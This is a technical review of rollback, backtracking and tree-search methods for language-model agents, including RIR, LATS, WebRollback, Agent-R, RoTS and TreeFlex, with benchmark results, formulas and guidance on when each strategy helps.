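Yu and colleagues tested incomplete versions of RIR on 271 tasks from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RIR | 36.67% | 76.75% | 79.70% |
| Memory without rollback | 33.95% | 70.48% | 75.64% |
| Rollback without memory for the agent | 35.42% | 69.37% | 74.17% |
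| Reviews on request and at fixed intervals | 36.90% | 69.00% | 76.38% |
| Reviews on request only | 34.32% | 73.43% | 73.43% |
| Reviews at fixed intervals only | 33.58% | 74.54% | 73.80% |
| Reviews at adaptive intervals only | 34.32% | 72.32% | 70.11% |

Combining rollback and memory worked better than either alone with all three models. With DeepSeek-V3, the full system solved 17 more tasks than memory alone and 20 more than rollback alone. With the weakest model, it solved only a few more tasks than either alone.

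Removing a part did less harm here than in AgentRewind. With DeepSeek-V3, even the versions with only memory or only rollback scored slightly above the 67.89% of an agent with no recovery system. This is probably because both versions keep the context and the environment in matching states. With memory alone, neither is rolled back, and with rollback alone, both go back together. AgentRewind's worst version restored only one of them. Another possible reason is that destructive mistakes are less common in ScienceWorld than on MettleBench.

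The evidence for the adaptive schedule is weaker. With DeepSeek-V3, switching from adaptive to fixed intervals in the full system lowered success by 7.75 percentage points, even though the harness performed more reviews and rollbacks. Some of those rollbacks probably interrupted runs that were going well. But with scheduled reviews alone, the adaptive schedule did worse than the fixed one for both stronger models, which suggests that the formula alone does not explain the gain. It may work well only together with the agent's own requests, or chance may account for part of the difference.

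RIR seldom rolls back. With DeepSeek-V3, it averaged 0.92 rollbacks per task but needed 9.85 extra model calls, most of them for reviews. The reviews are therefore the first place to cut costs, since fewer rollbacks would save little.

### What RIR's theorem proves

Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem about the choice of restore point. It compares two sets of recovery policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do at each rollback. Policies in the larger set, Π_RIR, may return to any available checkpoint, while those in the smaller set, Πⱼ, may use only some rollback depths, for example only a full restart. Everything else is the same, including the agent, the information it gets, its options for updating the memory, and its budget.

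A policy with free choice can copy any restricted policy. To imitate one that always restarts, it only has to choose the first checkpoint every time. The smaller set is therefore contained in the larger one. If V* is the highest success probability that policies in a set can reach or approach, it follows that

V*(Π_RIR) ≥ V*(Πⱼ).

In other words, having more restore points to choose from cannot lower the best attainable result. A particular system may still fall short of that result, and Yu and colleagues themselves call the theorem a statement about capacity, not a guarantee of performance.

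In their own experiments, Qwen3.8-27B solved 71.96% of the ScienceWorld tasks when it chose directly from all checkpoints, without first narrowing the range. That was ten fewer tasks than the version that kept the memory but never went back, which solved 75.64%. A perfect selector with the same checkpoints would have done at least as well as never going back, because it could always have chosen to stay at the present state. Always restarting, with the memory intact, did about as badly as choosing directly, at 71.59%. With this model, adding rollback to the memory helped only when the checkpoint was chosen in two stages.

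## When does rollback beat greedy execution, and when does tree search?

Greedy execution and rollback both follow one path at a time. In tree search, the harness compares alternatives even when nothing has gone wrong, so it needs many more model calls and returns to earlier states far more often. Several research groups reported large gains from tree search in 2023 and 2024. But in a September 2026 comparison that limited the number of steps, a tree-search agent usually did worse than a greedy one.

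### Best-first search on websites

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, brought tree search to realistic websites. They used best-first search, in which the harness keeps a list of states it could continue from, called the frontier, and always picks the one with the highest score. A search works as follows:

1. The harness takes the highest-scoring state from the frontier. At first, this is the current page.
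2. A model looks at the screenshots so far and judges whether the task is complete (1), incomplete but on track (0.5) or failing (0). The harness collects 20 such judgments and averages them.
3. If the score reaches a set threshold, or the harness has examined 20 states, the search ends and the agent goes to the best state found.
4. Otherwise, the harness samples 20 suggestions for the next action. It adds the states that the five most frequent suggestions lead to, and starts again at step 1.

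Until the harness visits a new state, that state has the score of the page that links to it. Suppose an agent is looking for a red car on a classified ads site, and the home page scores 0.5. The harness first follows the link to motorcycles. That page scores only 0.1, so its links enter the frontier at 0.1, and the harness goes back to the home page's other links, which still score 0.5.

With GPT-4o and a limit of five actions, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 web tasks that involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. A greedy agent allowed 30 actions reached only 19.8% on VisualWebArena, so extra actions helped much less than search. WebOperator later did much better than 19.2% on WebArena with the same model.

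A simpler alternative is re-ranking, in which the agent completes several separate attempts and an evaluator picks the best. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, re-ranking's success rate levelled off at about 30%, compared with 24.5% for a single greedy attempt. Tree search reached 32.0% when it examined up to five states per search and 37.0% with up to 20. Unlike re-ranking, tree search can drop a bad branch before completing it.

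### Monte Carlo tree search

Best-first search can neglect a good branch because of one low score. Monte Carlo tree search reduces this risk by also favouring states it has seldom tried. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to computer Go. Language models use a version without an opponent.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted it to agents. Their system, LATS, repeats six operations:

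1. **Selection:** Starting from the initial state, the harness repeatedly moves to the most promising next state until it reaches one it has not yet explored further.
2. **Expansion:** The model proposes several actions from there, and the harness carries out each of them.
3. **Evaluation:** The model scores the resulting states. The score also depends on how often the model proposed the same action.
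4. **Simulation:** The agent continues from the highest-scoring state until the attempt ends.
5. **Backpropagation:** The harness uses the result to update the average value of every state on the path.
6. **Reflection:** If the attempt failed, the model writes down what went wrong, and later attempts can use the note.

In the selection step, the harness picks the state s with the highest value of

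UCT(s) = V(s) + w · √(ln N(p) / N(s)).

V(s) is the state's average value, N(s) is its number of visits, N(p) is the number of visits to the state before it, and w sets how much the search explores. Suppose w = 1 and the harness has visited the earlier state ten times. One option has an average value of 0.7 after eight visits, and another has 0.5 after two. Their UCT values are about 1.24 and 1.57, so the harness tries the second option even though its average is lower.

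The table shows the original results with GPT-3.5. HotPotQA consists of questions that require several Wikipedia articles to answer, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Best of several ReAct attempts | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 32% | 38% | 63% |
| WebShop | 28% | 32% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 56.9% | Not reported | 83.8% |

On HotPotQA, the environment told the agents whether each answer was correct, which they would not learn when answering a real user's question. This feedback alone does not explain the gain, because ReAct reached only 42% even with 250 attempts. The WebShop gain is five of 50 tasks.

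The agent only reads Wikipedia on HotPotQA, so the harness can return to an earlier state just by reusing the earlier text.

Software repair also suits tree search, because Git can restore earlier versions of the code. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, saved each version as a commit and selected the next state with the formula

V + C · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + αe^(−β(d − 1)) − γ√d.

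The first two terms have the same role as in LATS, where N(s, a) is the number of times the harness has tried action a in state s. The last two terms favour states near the start and penalise depth d, so the search explores widely before it goes deep.

An evaluator model scores each step from −100 to 100 and explains the score. If the harness later tries another action from the same earlier state, the agent sees this explanation. In one task, the agent's tests passed and it declared the work finished, but the evaluator gave the solution a low score because the tests did not cover some cases. After going back, the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then fixed the code. Without such explanations, agents often repeated nearly the same action.

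On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 25.7% to 31.0%, or about 16 more issues solved. The average relative gain across five models was 23%. The baseline was a single run of the same agent, so some of the gain may have come from having more attempts.

All three systems needed far more computation than a greedy run:

| System | Extent of the search | Return to an earlier state |
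|---|---|---|
| Best-first search | Up to 20 states per search, and up to 20 times as many model calls | Reset the website and replay the actions |
| LATS on HotPotQA | Up to 50 attempts; about 67 states and 173,000 tokens in a successful search | Reuse the earlier text |
| SWE-Search | Up to 100 iterations, with at most three branches per state | Check out a Git commit |

With best-first search, examining 20 states could mean resetting the website almost 20 times.

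### WebRollback: separate decisions about when and where

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *WebRollback*, tried to get the benefit of going back without so many returns. Their agent follows one path, and a model decides directly whether to leave it:

1. The action module chooses an action, and the harness carries it out.
2. The critique module compares the pages before and after the action and decides whether to continue or go back. Its instructions are to go back only when it is sure that the current state will not lead to progress.
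3. If the decision is to go back, the rollback module reads the list of earlier steps, names the one to return to, and writes down lessons from the failed path.
4. The harness opens the URL saved at that step and removes the later steps from the trajectory. The action module then sees the lessons and the actions already tried from that page.

One rollback can cover several steps. The greedy agent in the comparison could also press the back button or return to the starting page, but it had no separate modules to decide when and where to go.

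The table shows the share of tasks completed on WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites, with a limit of 16 steps. It covers 342 tasks and averages three runs. A state switch is a return to an earlier saved state.

| Model | Greedy | Best-first | Rollback | Switches, best-first | Switches, rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% | 4.3 | 2.1 |
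| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 33.9% | 32.3% | 37.4% | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 28.8% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 4.7 | 3.1 |

Rollback completed about 21 more tasks than greedy execution with Llama-3.3-70B, but its lead with Qwen2.5-72B was smaller than the variation between runs. Rollback also completed the most tasks with all four models on Mind2Web-Live, a much smaller benchmark. GPT-4o completed 38.5% of 100 randomly chosen tasks with greedy execution, 32.8% with best-first search and 43.5% with rollback.

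According to Zhang and colleagues, best-first search switches often because half-finished tasks are hard to score. For example, an empty search form may look less promising than a page of irrelevant results, even though the agent needs the form to continue. The greedy agent, by contrast, stayed too long. It got into trouble that required recovery in 19% of tasks, compared with 7% for the agent with rollback.

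Rollback helped more when the agent had steps left afterwards. In a test on 100 tasks, greedy execution, rollback and tree search performed similarly with a limit of eight steps. As the limit rose to 16, 24 and 32, rollback and tree search, which could both return to saved states, improved faster than greedy execution, and rollback did best.

The two small models first had to learn the basic task. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B completed about 3% of WebVoyager tasks with every strategy. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on successful examples from Qwen2.5-72B, which raised its greedy success rate to 33.9%. Adding rollback raised it by another 3.5 percentage points, so training mattered far more than the choice of strategy.

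These models are old, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that rollback fixed here. The step counts also leave out the critique after each action and the call that chooses each restore point, so the comparison is fair for browser actions but not for total computation.

### The same step limits for every method

Yu and colleagues compared greedy execution, tree search and rollback on three models, including the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Agents could take up to 50 steps in ALFWorld, 100 in ScienceWorld and 24 in GAIA, a set of questions that require web search, files and code. The table shows success rates, with ReAct as the greedy baseline.

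| Model and benchmark | ReAct | LATS | GA-Rollback | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, ALFWorld | 67.2% | 67.9% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, ScienceWorld | 31.4% | 29.2% | 26.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, GAIA | 19.1% | 15.8% | 18.4% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, ALFWorld | 85.8% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, ScienceWorld | 67.9% | 65.3% | 53.5% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GAIA | 34.9% | 32.9% | 27.0% | 37.5% |
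| Qwen3.8-27B, ALFWorld | 96.3% | 90.3% | 89.6% | 99.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ScienceWorld | 70.1% | 64.2% | 72.3% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, GAIA | 49.3% | 47.4% | 48.0% | 50.7% |

LATS did worse than ReAct in eight of the nine settings, and GA-Rollback did worse than ReAct in seven. RIR beat every other method in the main comparison in eight of the nine. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion reached 52.6%. Reflexion had an advantage there because the 24-step limit applied separately to each of its two attempts.

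A likely reason for LATS's poor results is that it used up its budget on exploration. Yu and colleagues let it try three actions per expansion and simulate up to five steps ahead. If it tried three actions at each of those steps, as the original method does, one round of search would take 15 actions. The original experiments allowed 30 to 50 complete attempts on similar tasks, while Yu and colleagues allowed at most eight rounds. Their results are good evidence against LATS on a small budget, but weak evidence about tree search with a large one.

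Unnecessary rollbacks may explain some of GA-Rollback's losses. In ScienceWorld, it rolled back about three times per task, while RIR did so about once. But the number of rollbacks can't be the whole explanation, because with Qwen3.8-27B, GA-Rollback rolled back 3.1 times per ScienceWorld task and still did slightly better than ReAct.

Rollbacks alone cannot explain why GA-Rollback did worse than ReAct on ALFWorld. With DeepSeek-V3, GA-Rollback averaged only 0.22 rollbacks per task. Even if each had ruined a different task that would otherwise have succeeded, the success rate would have fallen by about 22 percentage points, but it was 23 points below ReAct's. With Qwen3.8-27B, the same calculation gives a loss of at most 5 points, but the gap was nearly 7. The assistant's feedback or the way Yu and colleagues set up the method may also have contributed.

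Yu and colleagues also chose the settings for RIR's competitors, and such choices can have a large effect. In GA-Rollback's original paper, ReAct solved 89.6% of ALFWorld tasks with Qwen2.5-14B, but in Yu and colleagues' tests it solved only 67.2% with the newer Qwen3-14B. That difference is larger than most gaps between methods in the table. The budgets may not have been strictly equal either, because RIR's limits cover the agent's steps and rollbacks, while the paper counts RIR's reviews separately.

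Adding Reflexion's notes and a second attempt helped GA-Rollback considerably, as it had in the original paper. With DeepSeek-V3, its average over the three benchmarks rose by 13.5 percentage points to 61.2%, still slightly below ReAct's. With Qwen3.8-27B, the average rose by 4.8 points to 74.8%, above ReAct's.

### How good does the evaluator have to be?

Both tree search and rollback depend on an evaluator, which may be a model, a test or both. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured this dependence by controlling the evaluator's accuracy. A small model wrote database queries and short programs for maths problems. The researchers gave the evaluator the right answers, then reversed its scores in a chosen share of cases.

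Chen and colleagues found that tree search did worse than re-ranking and repeated correction when the evaluator's accuracy was 80% or lower. Tree search improved sharply at 90%, and they concluded that it needs at least this accuracy to clearly outperform re-ranking. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

Tree search is more sensitive to wrong scores than re-ranking because it relies on them repeatedly, whereas re-ranking compares only finished attempts and so depends on far fewer judgments. As a simplified example, suppose a search has to choose correctly five times in a row and cannot recover from a wrong choice. An evaluator that is right 80% of the time makes all five choices correctly in 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of cases, and one that is right 90% of the time does so in 59%.

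The next tests used real evaluators. On one set of database queries, letting GPT-3.5 see the results of running each query raised its accuracy at judging them from 67% to 90%. With this evaluator, tree search produced the right result for 66.0% of the questions and re-ranking for 67.0%. With a perfect evaluator, the figures were 76.2% and 71.0%. An evaluator's 90% accuracy on a fixed test therefore didn't guarantee that tree search would beat re-ranking, partly because the search produces new candidates that may be harder to judge.

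The threshold is a historical result for older models writing short programs, and it does not transfer directly to agents. Koh and colleagues varied the evaluator on the 200 web tasks described above:

| Evaluator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (greedy execution) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgment | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a weaker model, 20 judgments | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 judgments | 32.5% |
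| GPT-4o, average of 20 judgments | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own check | 43.5% |

Here even a weak evaluator was better than none, and with 20 judgments from GPT-4o, tree search also beat re-ranking. The evaluator saw real web pages, and the search could return from a bad branch, which may have made individual errors less harmful. Still, results were 15 percentage points higher with the perfect evaluator than with the worst one, about twice the gain from search on the full benchmark.

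More recent work also finds that poorly guided search can make results worse. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tested agents on questions that require several searches. Tree search without step scores did worse than separate parallel attempts because it spread the budget over too many dead ends. The proposed method scores each step and becomes greedier as the budget runs out. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) reports that a larger search budget can lower accuracy on maths problems, and proposes a different way of selecting branches to prevent this.

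Branching less often also saves computation. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025), a method for reasoning problems, first checks whether a step needs alternatives, either by asking a model or by seeing whether several sampled steps agree. An agent could use a similar check to avoid comparing alternatives for routine steps, such as closing a cookie banner.

### Choosing a strategy

The table gives rough guidance based on these experiments. The conditions can conflict, for example when a task is long but the step budget is small.

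| Condition | Greedy execution | Rollback | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a state | Impossible or unreliable | Reliable, even if slow | Reliable and fast |
| Evaluator | Gives no useful signal | Recognises clear failures | Ranks unfinished attempts well |
| Step budget | Small | Leaves room for a second try | Large |
| Task length | Short | Long, with good work to keep | A few important choices |
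| Model | Rarely fails | Sometimes fails, but can use feedback | Often suggests the right action, but not first |

Restoring a state by a slow method such as replay hardly matters for a single rollback, but the delays add up over the many returns of a tree search. With snapshots as fast as DeltaBox's, model calls become the main source of delay. Tree search also carries out actions that it later abandons, which is dangerous when restoration can't undo all their effects. If the harness tries five actions and one of them is "place order", the shop receives a real order. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking such actions during the search.

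Recognising a failed run is often easier than ranking unfinished ones, which tree search has to do. A failed test may be enough to trigger a rollback, but two half-written programs can both fail every test even though only one is on the right track. Chen and colleagues saw this problem even with a perfect evaluator. On one set of database queries, tree search failed in 25 cases that repeated correction solved. In 12 of those cases, it had picked the wrong partial query from several with the same score.

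**Step budget.** Rollback is only useful if the agent can still finish afterwards. Suppose an agent has 24 steps and discovers at step 18 that it made a mistake at step 5. If finishing from the earlier state takes ten steps, the agent can't do it in the six it has left, and it may do better to repair what it can from the present state. If it had discovered the mistake at step 10, it would have had 14 steps left, enough to roll back and finish.

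The number of possible paths grows quickly with task length. With five options at each step, there are 25 two-step paths but almost 10 million ten-step paths, so tree search depends more on its scores in longer tasks. Koh and colleagues found that search raised success by 9.5 percentage points on tasks that take a person four to nine actions, but by 4.7 on longer ones, partly because it looked at most five steps ahead. Rollback has more to offer on long tasks because it preserves earlier work, which makes AgentRewind's lead over restarting informative. In Yu and colleagues' comparison using Qwen3.8-27B, RIR led ReAct by 9.6 points in ScienceWorld, where the limit was 100 steps, and by 1.3 in GAIA, where it was 24. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so length may not be the only reason.

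A very weak model may not benefit from going back because it cannot find a better action, as with Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning. A very strong model has few failures to fix and many successful runs that going back could ruin. Suppose a recovery system rescues 30% of the runs that would otherwise fail. By the formula from Vasudev and colleagues, it helps an agent that fails 60% of the time as long as it ruins fewer than 45% of the runs that would have succeeded. For an agent that fails only 10% of the time, that limit drops to about 3%. A strong agent should therefore go back only on clear evidence, such as a failed test, while a weaker one can act on less certain signals.

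## Can models be trained to backtrack well?

Most of the systems described so far add rollback around a model without changing the model. A few involve training. BacktrackAgent's judge learned from recorded mistakes, WebRollback's small models learned from a larger model's successful runs, and ReRail generated recoveries from errors made many steps earlier. How well a model learns to recover depends largely on what its training examples contain.

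### Why successful examples teach little about recovery

Agents often learn from demonstrations, which are successful trajectories by people or stronger models. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to choose the recorded action in each recorded situation. It does this by minimising the average of

−log π(a | h, x),

where x is the task, h is the history up to that point in the demonstration, a is the next recorded action, and π is the probability that the model gives to that action. Every history h comes from a demonstration. Once the model acts on its own, a single wrong click can lead to a page that no demonstration contains, and the model has had no practice in getting back from there.

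*Clearing the Fog* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that going back made up 0.10% of the actions in human demonstrations for WebShop, and that nobody opened a second page of search results or returned to the home page. A model fine-tuned on standard demonstrations never did any of these things when tested. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, so it can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries. Two such methods raised the share of these actions to only 0.11% and 0.35%.

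Demonstrations that include errors can teach the model to make those errors. Suppose a recording of the online shop example contains the wrong database name at step 4 and a correction after step 9. Fine-tuning on every action would teach the correction, but it would also make the model more likely to enter the wrong name. The usual remedy is to keep the wrong actions in the context but exclude them from the loss, so that the model learns to correct the mistake without learning to make it.

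### Agent-R: joining a failed attempt to a successful one

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R*, build such examples from the model's own attempts:

1. The model explores each training task with Monte Carlo tree search, which produces good and bad trajectories that share a beginning.
2. The model reads a bad trajectory and names the first action that it recognises as wrong.
3. A program cuts the bad trajectory after that action and adds a short, prewritten reflection. It then appends the good trajectory from the point where the two diverged.
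4. Fine-tuning covers the reflection and the good actions, but not the bad ones. The training data also include complete good trajectories and ordinary conversations.

The researchers repeated this three times, using the newly trained model each time. As the model improved, it detected errors earlier in its bad trajectories.

The joined trajectory contains no action that leads back to the point of divergence. If the bad attempt opened a blue pair of shoes and the good one opened a red pair from the same results page, the trajectory goes straight from the blue pair to the red one. This matches a setup where a harness restores the earlier state. Without such a harness, the agent has to navigate back to the results page itself.

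Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on WebShop, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a text game about crafting items. To test recovery directly, they also took runs in which the untrained model had scored zero, cut them at a random step, and let each trained model continue. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Training method | Tasks from the beginning | Continuing failed runs |
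|---|---|---|
| Comparing good and bad trajectories (ETO) | 65.1 | 13.1 |
| Correction only at the end of the failed attempt | 62.4 | 35.7 |
| Agent-R | 70.7 | 46.8 |

ETO did better than late correction on whole tasks but much worse on failed runs. Training can therefore raise a model's success rate by preventing errors while teaching it little about recovering from them, and ordinary benchmark scores don't measure recovery separately. A model trained only on its own fully successful trajectories scored 10.8 on the failed runs. Agent-R's models also got stuck in loops less often.

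### RoTS: learning from the errors agents really make

Agents and people make different mistakes. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared failed runs by 12 desktop agents with existing training data. The errors in the training data were mostly slips, such as wrong clicks, that are immediately visible. The agents more often made bad plans or misjudged their progress, and these errors could take several steps to show.

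Bu and colleagues built GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark of 1,216 test cases, to measure recovery from such errors. Each case replays a run into a faulty state and lets the agent take over up to five steps after the decisive error. Noticing an error was not enough to recover from it. GPT 5.1 noticed about 34% of errors both alone and when combined with a separate model that located items on the screen. But when taking over one step after the error, it completed 16.5% of the tasks alone and 44.2% with the second model.

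Their training method, RoTS, creates recovery examples by growing a tree of attempts for each task. It starts with four ordinary runs and then repeats two operations 32 times:

- **Finding new errors:** The harness replays a successful run up to a state where the agent is likely to go wrong, and the agent continues from there.
- **Recovering from known errors:** A model locates an error in a failed run and writes advice, drawing on what happened in neighbouring branches. The harness replays the run up to the faulty state, and an agent tries to recover with this advice.

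To find states where errors are likely, a critic model judges several possible next actions from each state. If it judges a share rᵢ of them correct, the state's score is

fᵢ = (1 − rᵢ) + c · √(ln(Vₚ + 1) / (Vᵢ + 1)).

Vᵢ is the number of times the harness has already branched from this state, Vₚ is the same number for the state before it, and c sets how strongly the method favours states it has seldom tried. If only one of four proposed actions is right, the first term is 0.75.

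Fine-tuning uses only the steps the critics judge correct, including those from failed runs. Earlier mistakes remain in the history, but the training examples omit the recovery advice, so the model has to learn to recover without it.

With 800,000 training steps, the larger model, RoTS-32B, completed 47.4% of OSWorld's desktop tasks, compared with 34.1% for the same-size OpenCUA-32B. It completed 33.8% of the tasks on all four attempts, compared with 15.5% for OpenCUA-32B. A smaller experiment measured how much the source of the errors mattered by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples in each version.

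| Ordinary examples | Recovery examples | Success after an error | OSWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people | None | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| From people | From people | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| From people | From agents | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| From agents | From agents | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Recovery examples made up 10% of the data in the last three versions. When Bu and colleagues varied this share, 10% gave the best result. At 30%, OSWorld success fell to 14.8%, below that of a model trained without any recovery examples. Training on too many recoveries may lead a model to look for errors where there are none, much as ReRail's less carefully trained model reset earlier work too readily.

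### Rolling back while collecting examples

Rollback can also improve the training data directly. *Speculative Rollback Correction for Quality-Diverse Web Agent Imitation* (2026) describes a method, SRC, in which a stronger model acts as teacher while a student model works on a task:

1. The student takes up to three actions.
2. The teacher reviews them and either accepts them or names the first harmful one. Its instructions are not to reject actions just because it would have chosen a different route.
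3. If the teacher finds a harmful action, the harness uses replay to return to the state before it.
4. The teacher supplies a better action from the restored state, and the student continues.

A program then checks whether the task succeeded. Only 14.2% of the 9,183 training examples came from the teacher's corrections. The rest are a varied selection of the student's own successful trajectories.

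On WebArena-Infinity, a set of simulated web applications, a student first trained on expert demonstrations completed 25.3% of tasks. With SRC, it completed 35.0%. Correcting actions after the run had finished gave 31.8%, and letting the expert take over at random gave 20.4%. On a second web benchmark, however, correction after the run did slightly better than SRC, at 26.8% against 24.0%. On three of the WebArena-Infinity applications, success during data collection was similar whether review came after every three actions (51.9%) or every seven (50.6%). Reviewing every action took about 30% more teacher queries than reviewing every three.

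SRC relies on replay, so it needs a resettable environment, but only during training. Because the harness removes the harmful action before the teacher responds, SRC mainly teaches a model what to do instead of the mistake, not how to deal with its effects. In robotics, *CARE* (2026) found that returning a robot to the end of the previous stage helped only a little, while training it on corrective movements helped much more.

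### TreeFlex: one model chooses a state and works from it

The methods above teach a model to choose better actions after an error, or to avoid the error. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFlex*, train a model to choose restore points as well. The harness saves states as nodes of a tree, and the same model alternates between two roles:

1. In the Reflection role, the model sees the task and a short summary of every saved node. It selects a node and writes an instruction for what to do there.
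2. The harness restores that node. For research questions, it restores the summaries along the path from the root to the node. For software tasks, it restores the files and, if there is room, the full context along that path.
3. In the Execution role, the model follows the instruction with its usual tools. It sees nothing from other branches. It ends by saving a new node with a summary or by proposing a final solution.
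4. Back in the Reflection role, the model selects the next node. If there is a proposal, it can approve it and end the search.

The model chooses whether to continue from the newest node, return to an older one, or start again from the root, without using a fixed rule or score.

In one search, the agent had to name a song whose video appeared in a December between 2013 and 2016. On its first attempt, it suggested the right song but gave an unsupported date. On its second, it found press releases from December 2015 but wrongly concluded that they conflicted with the question. The agent then started a new branch from the root to look for another song and found none. It returned to the node with the press releases, checked them again, and realised that 2015 was within the range.

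Training such a search is awkward because it doesn't form a single text. The model made each decision in a different restored context, and joining all the branches together would train it on a history that it never saw. Li and colleagues therefore train each output in the exact context in which the model wrote it, but treat the whole search as one sample with one result. For each task, the model carries out eight searches. Each output then gets an adjustment of

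A = (clip(R + Q, 0, 1) − R̄) / s.

R is 1 if the search succeeded and 0 if it failed, and R̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of R over the eight searches. Q is 0 or a penalty, for example for an invalid tool call, and "clip" keeps the sum between 0 and 1. If two of the eight searches succeed, R̄ is 0.25. Without penalties, the numerator is then 0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. Training makes the outputs in the successful searches more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. The reward does not favour going back, branching or any other shape of tree.

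Li and colleagues tested TreeFlex on two benchmarks. BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require evidence from several documents, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues. They compared it with a linear agent, which keeps everything in one context, and with FoldAgent, which can handle subtasks in temporary branches and keep only a report of each. All agents had the same limit on active context. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

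| System | BrowseComp-Plus, before | BrowseComp-Plus, after | SWE-bench Verified, before | SWE-bench Verified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear agent | 36.2% | 41.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| FoldAgent | 33.1% | 42.8% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| TreeFlex | 43.6% | 48.8% | 51.1% | 54.9% |

On BrowseComp-Plus, TreeFlex led the linear agent by 7.4 percentage points before training and 7.3 after. The lead therefore came from how TreeFlex organises the work, and training didn't increase it. On the software tasks, FoldAgent's original prompt put it at a disadvantage. The untrained model started a branch in only 2 of 1,500 runs, and most runs ended because the context was full. With a prompt that told it to divide the work into small branches, it solved 49.5% of the tasks before training, close to TreeFlex's 51.1%, but training lowered this to 45.2%.

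TreeFlex used far more computation. On BrowseComp-Plus, it generated about 5,700 tokens and made 30 search or reading calls per question, compared with 800 tokens and 5 calls for the linear agent. On SWE-bench Verified, its runs averaged 29.3 minutes, compared with 6.4 for FoldAgent.

Because of this difference, Li and colleagues also gave the linear agent several attempts per question and took the most common answer. Five attempts made 27 calls in total and gave 44.0% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for a single TreeFlex search. Eight attempts reached only 44.8%, although together they generated more text than one TreeFlex search. The eight attempts together opened an average of 5.3 different documents per question, compared with 5.2 for one TreeFlex search, so the repeated attempts mostly found the same evidence again. Voting over three FoldAgent attempts took more calls than one TreeFlex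 search and scored 3.5 percentage points lower, a difference within the margin of error.

### Better agents may go back less often

On the software tasks, training a model to backtrack well led it to backtrack less. Li and colleagues trained two versions of TreeFlex that differed in how they averaged the training signal. One weighted every token equally, which gave long searches more influence. The other, which became the main version, weighted every search equally.

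| Version | Runs that returned to an earlier node | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 51.1% |
| Trained, every token equal | 24.7% | 52.1% |
| Trained, every search equal | 12.2% | 54.9% |

The most successful version solved the task in 54.9% of runs but returned to an earlier node in only 12.2%. At least 42.7% of runs therefore succeeded without going back, so going back can account for at most 12.2 percentage points of the success rate.

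The decline has several possible explanations. The trained model may go back less often because it makes fewer mistakes. Many of the untrained model's returns may have been unnecessary. Training may also have suppressed some useful returns while improving other skills by more. A paired test like the one for Sentry, comparing runs with and without each return, could distinguish these explanations.

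On BrowseComp-Plus, the amount of branching did not predict accuracy. Li and colleagues trained seven versions of their model with different averaging rules and penalties. In one version, the share of searches with a branch rose from 49% to 83% during training, and the model answered 46.7% of the test questions correctly. In another, the share fell from 50% to 44%, and accuracy was 46.4%. The main version branched in 59% of searches by the end of training, and its accuracy was 48.8%.

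Li and colleagues trained each version only once. Another run with the same settings might produce different behaviour, so the results don't establish that a particular averaging rule causes more or less backtracking. They do show that models can reach similar accuracy with very different amounts of backtracking, so the number of returns is a poor measure of how well a model has learned to backtrack. Rewarding returns directly could encourage unnecessary ones.

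### Teaching an agent to explore

An agent may also go back when nothing has gone wrong, for example to check whether another page of results has cheaper shoes. Guan and colleagues found that this kind of exploration was almost absent from demonstrations and developed SAFARI to teach it.

Guan and colleagues first had GPT-4o collect examples with a tree-shaped history. Each node holds an action and a note, such as "right colour and size, but too expensive", and a pointer marks the current position. The agent can leave a poor branch and start another while keeping the notes from both. Near the step limit, it can return to the best product found so far. This history alone raised GPT-4o's average WebShop score from 0.58 to 0.71. To keep the examples from teaching aimless wandering, they sampled several trajectories per task, subtracted a small penalty for every step, and kept the best one if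 it fully succeeded.

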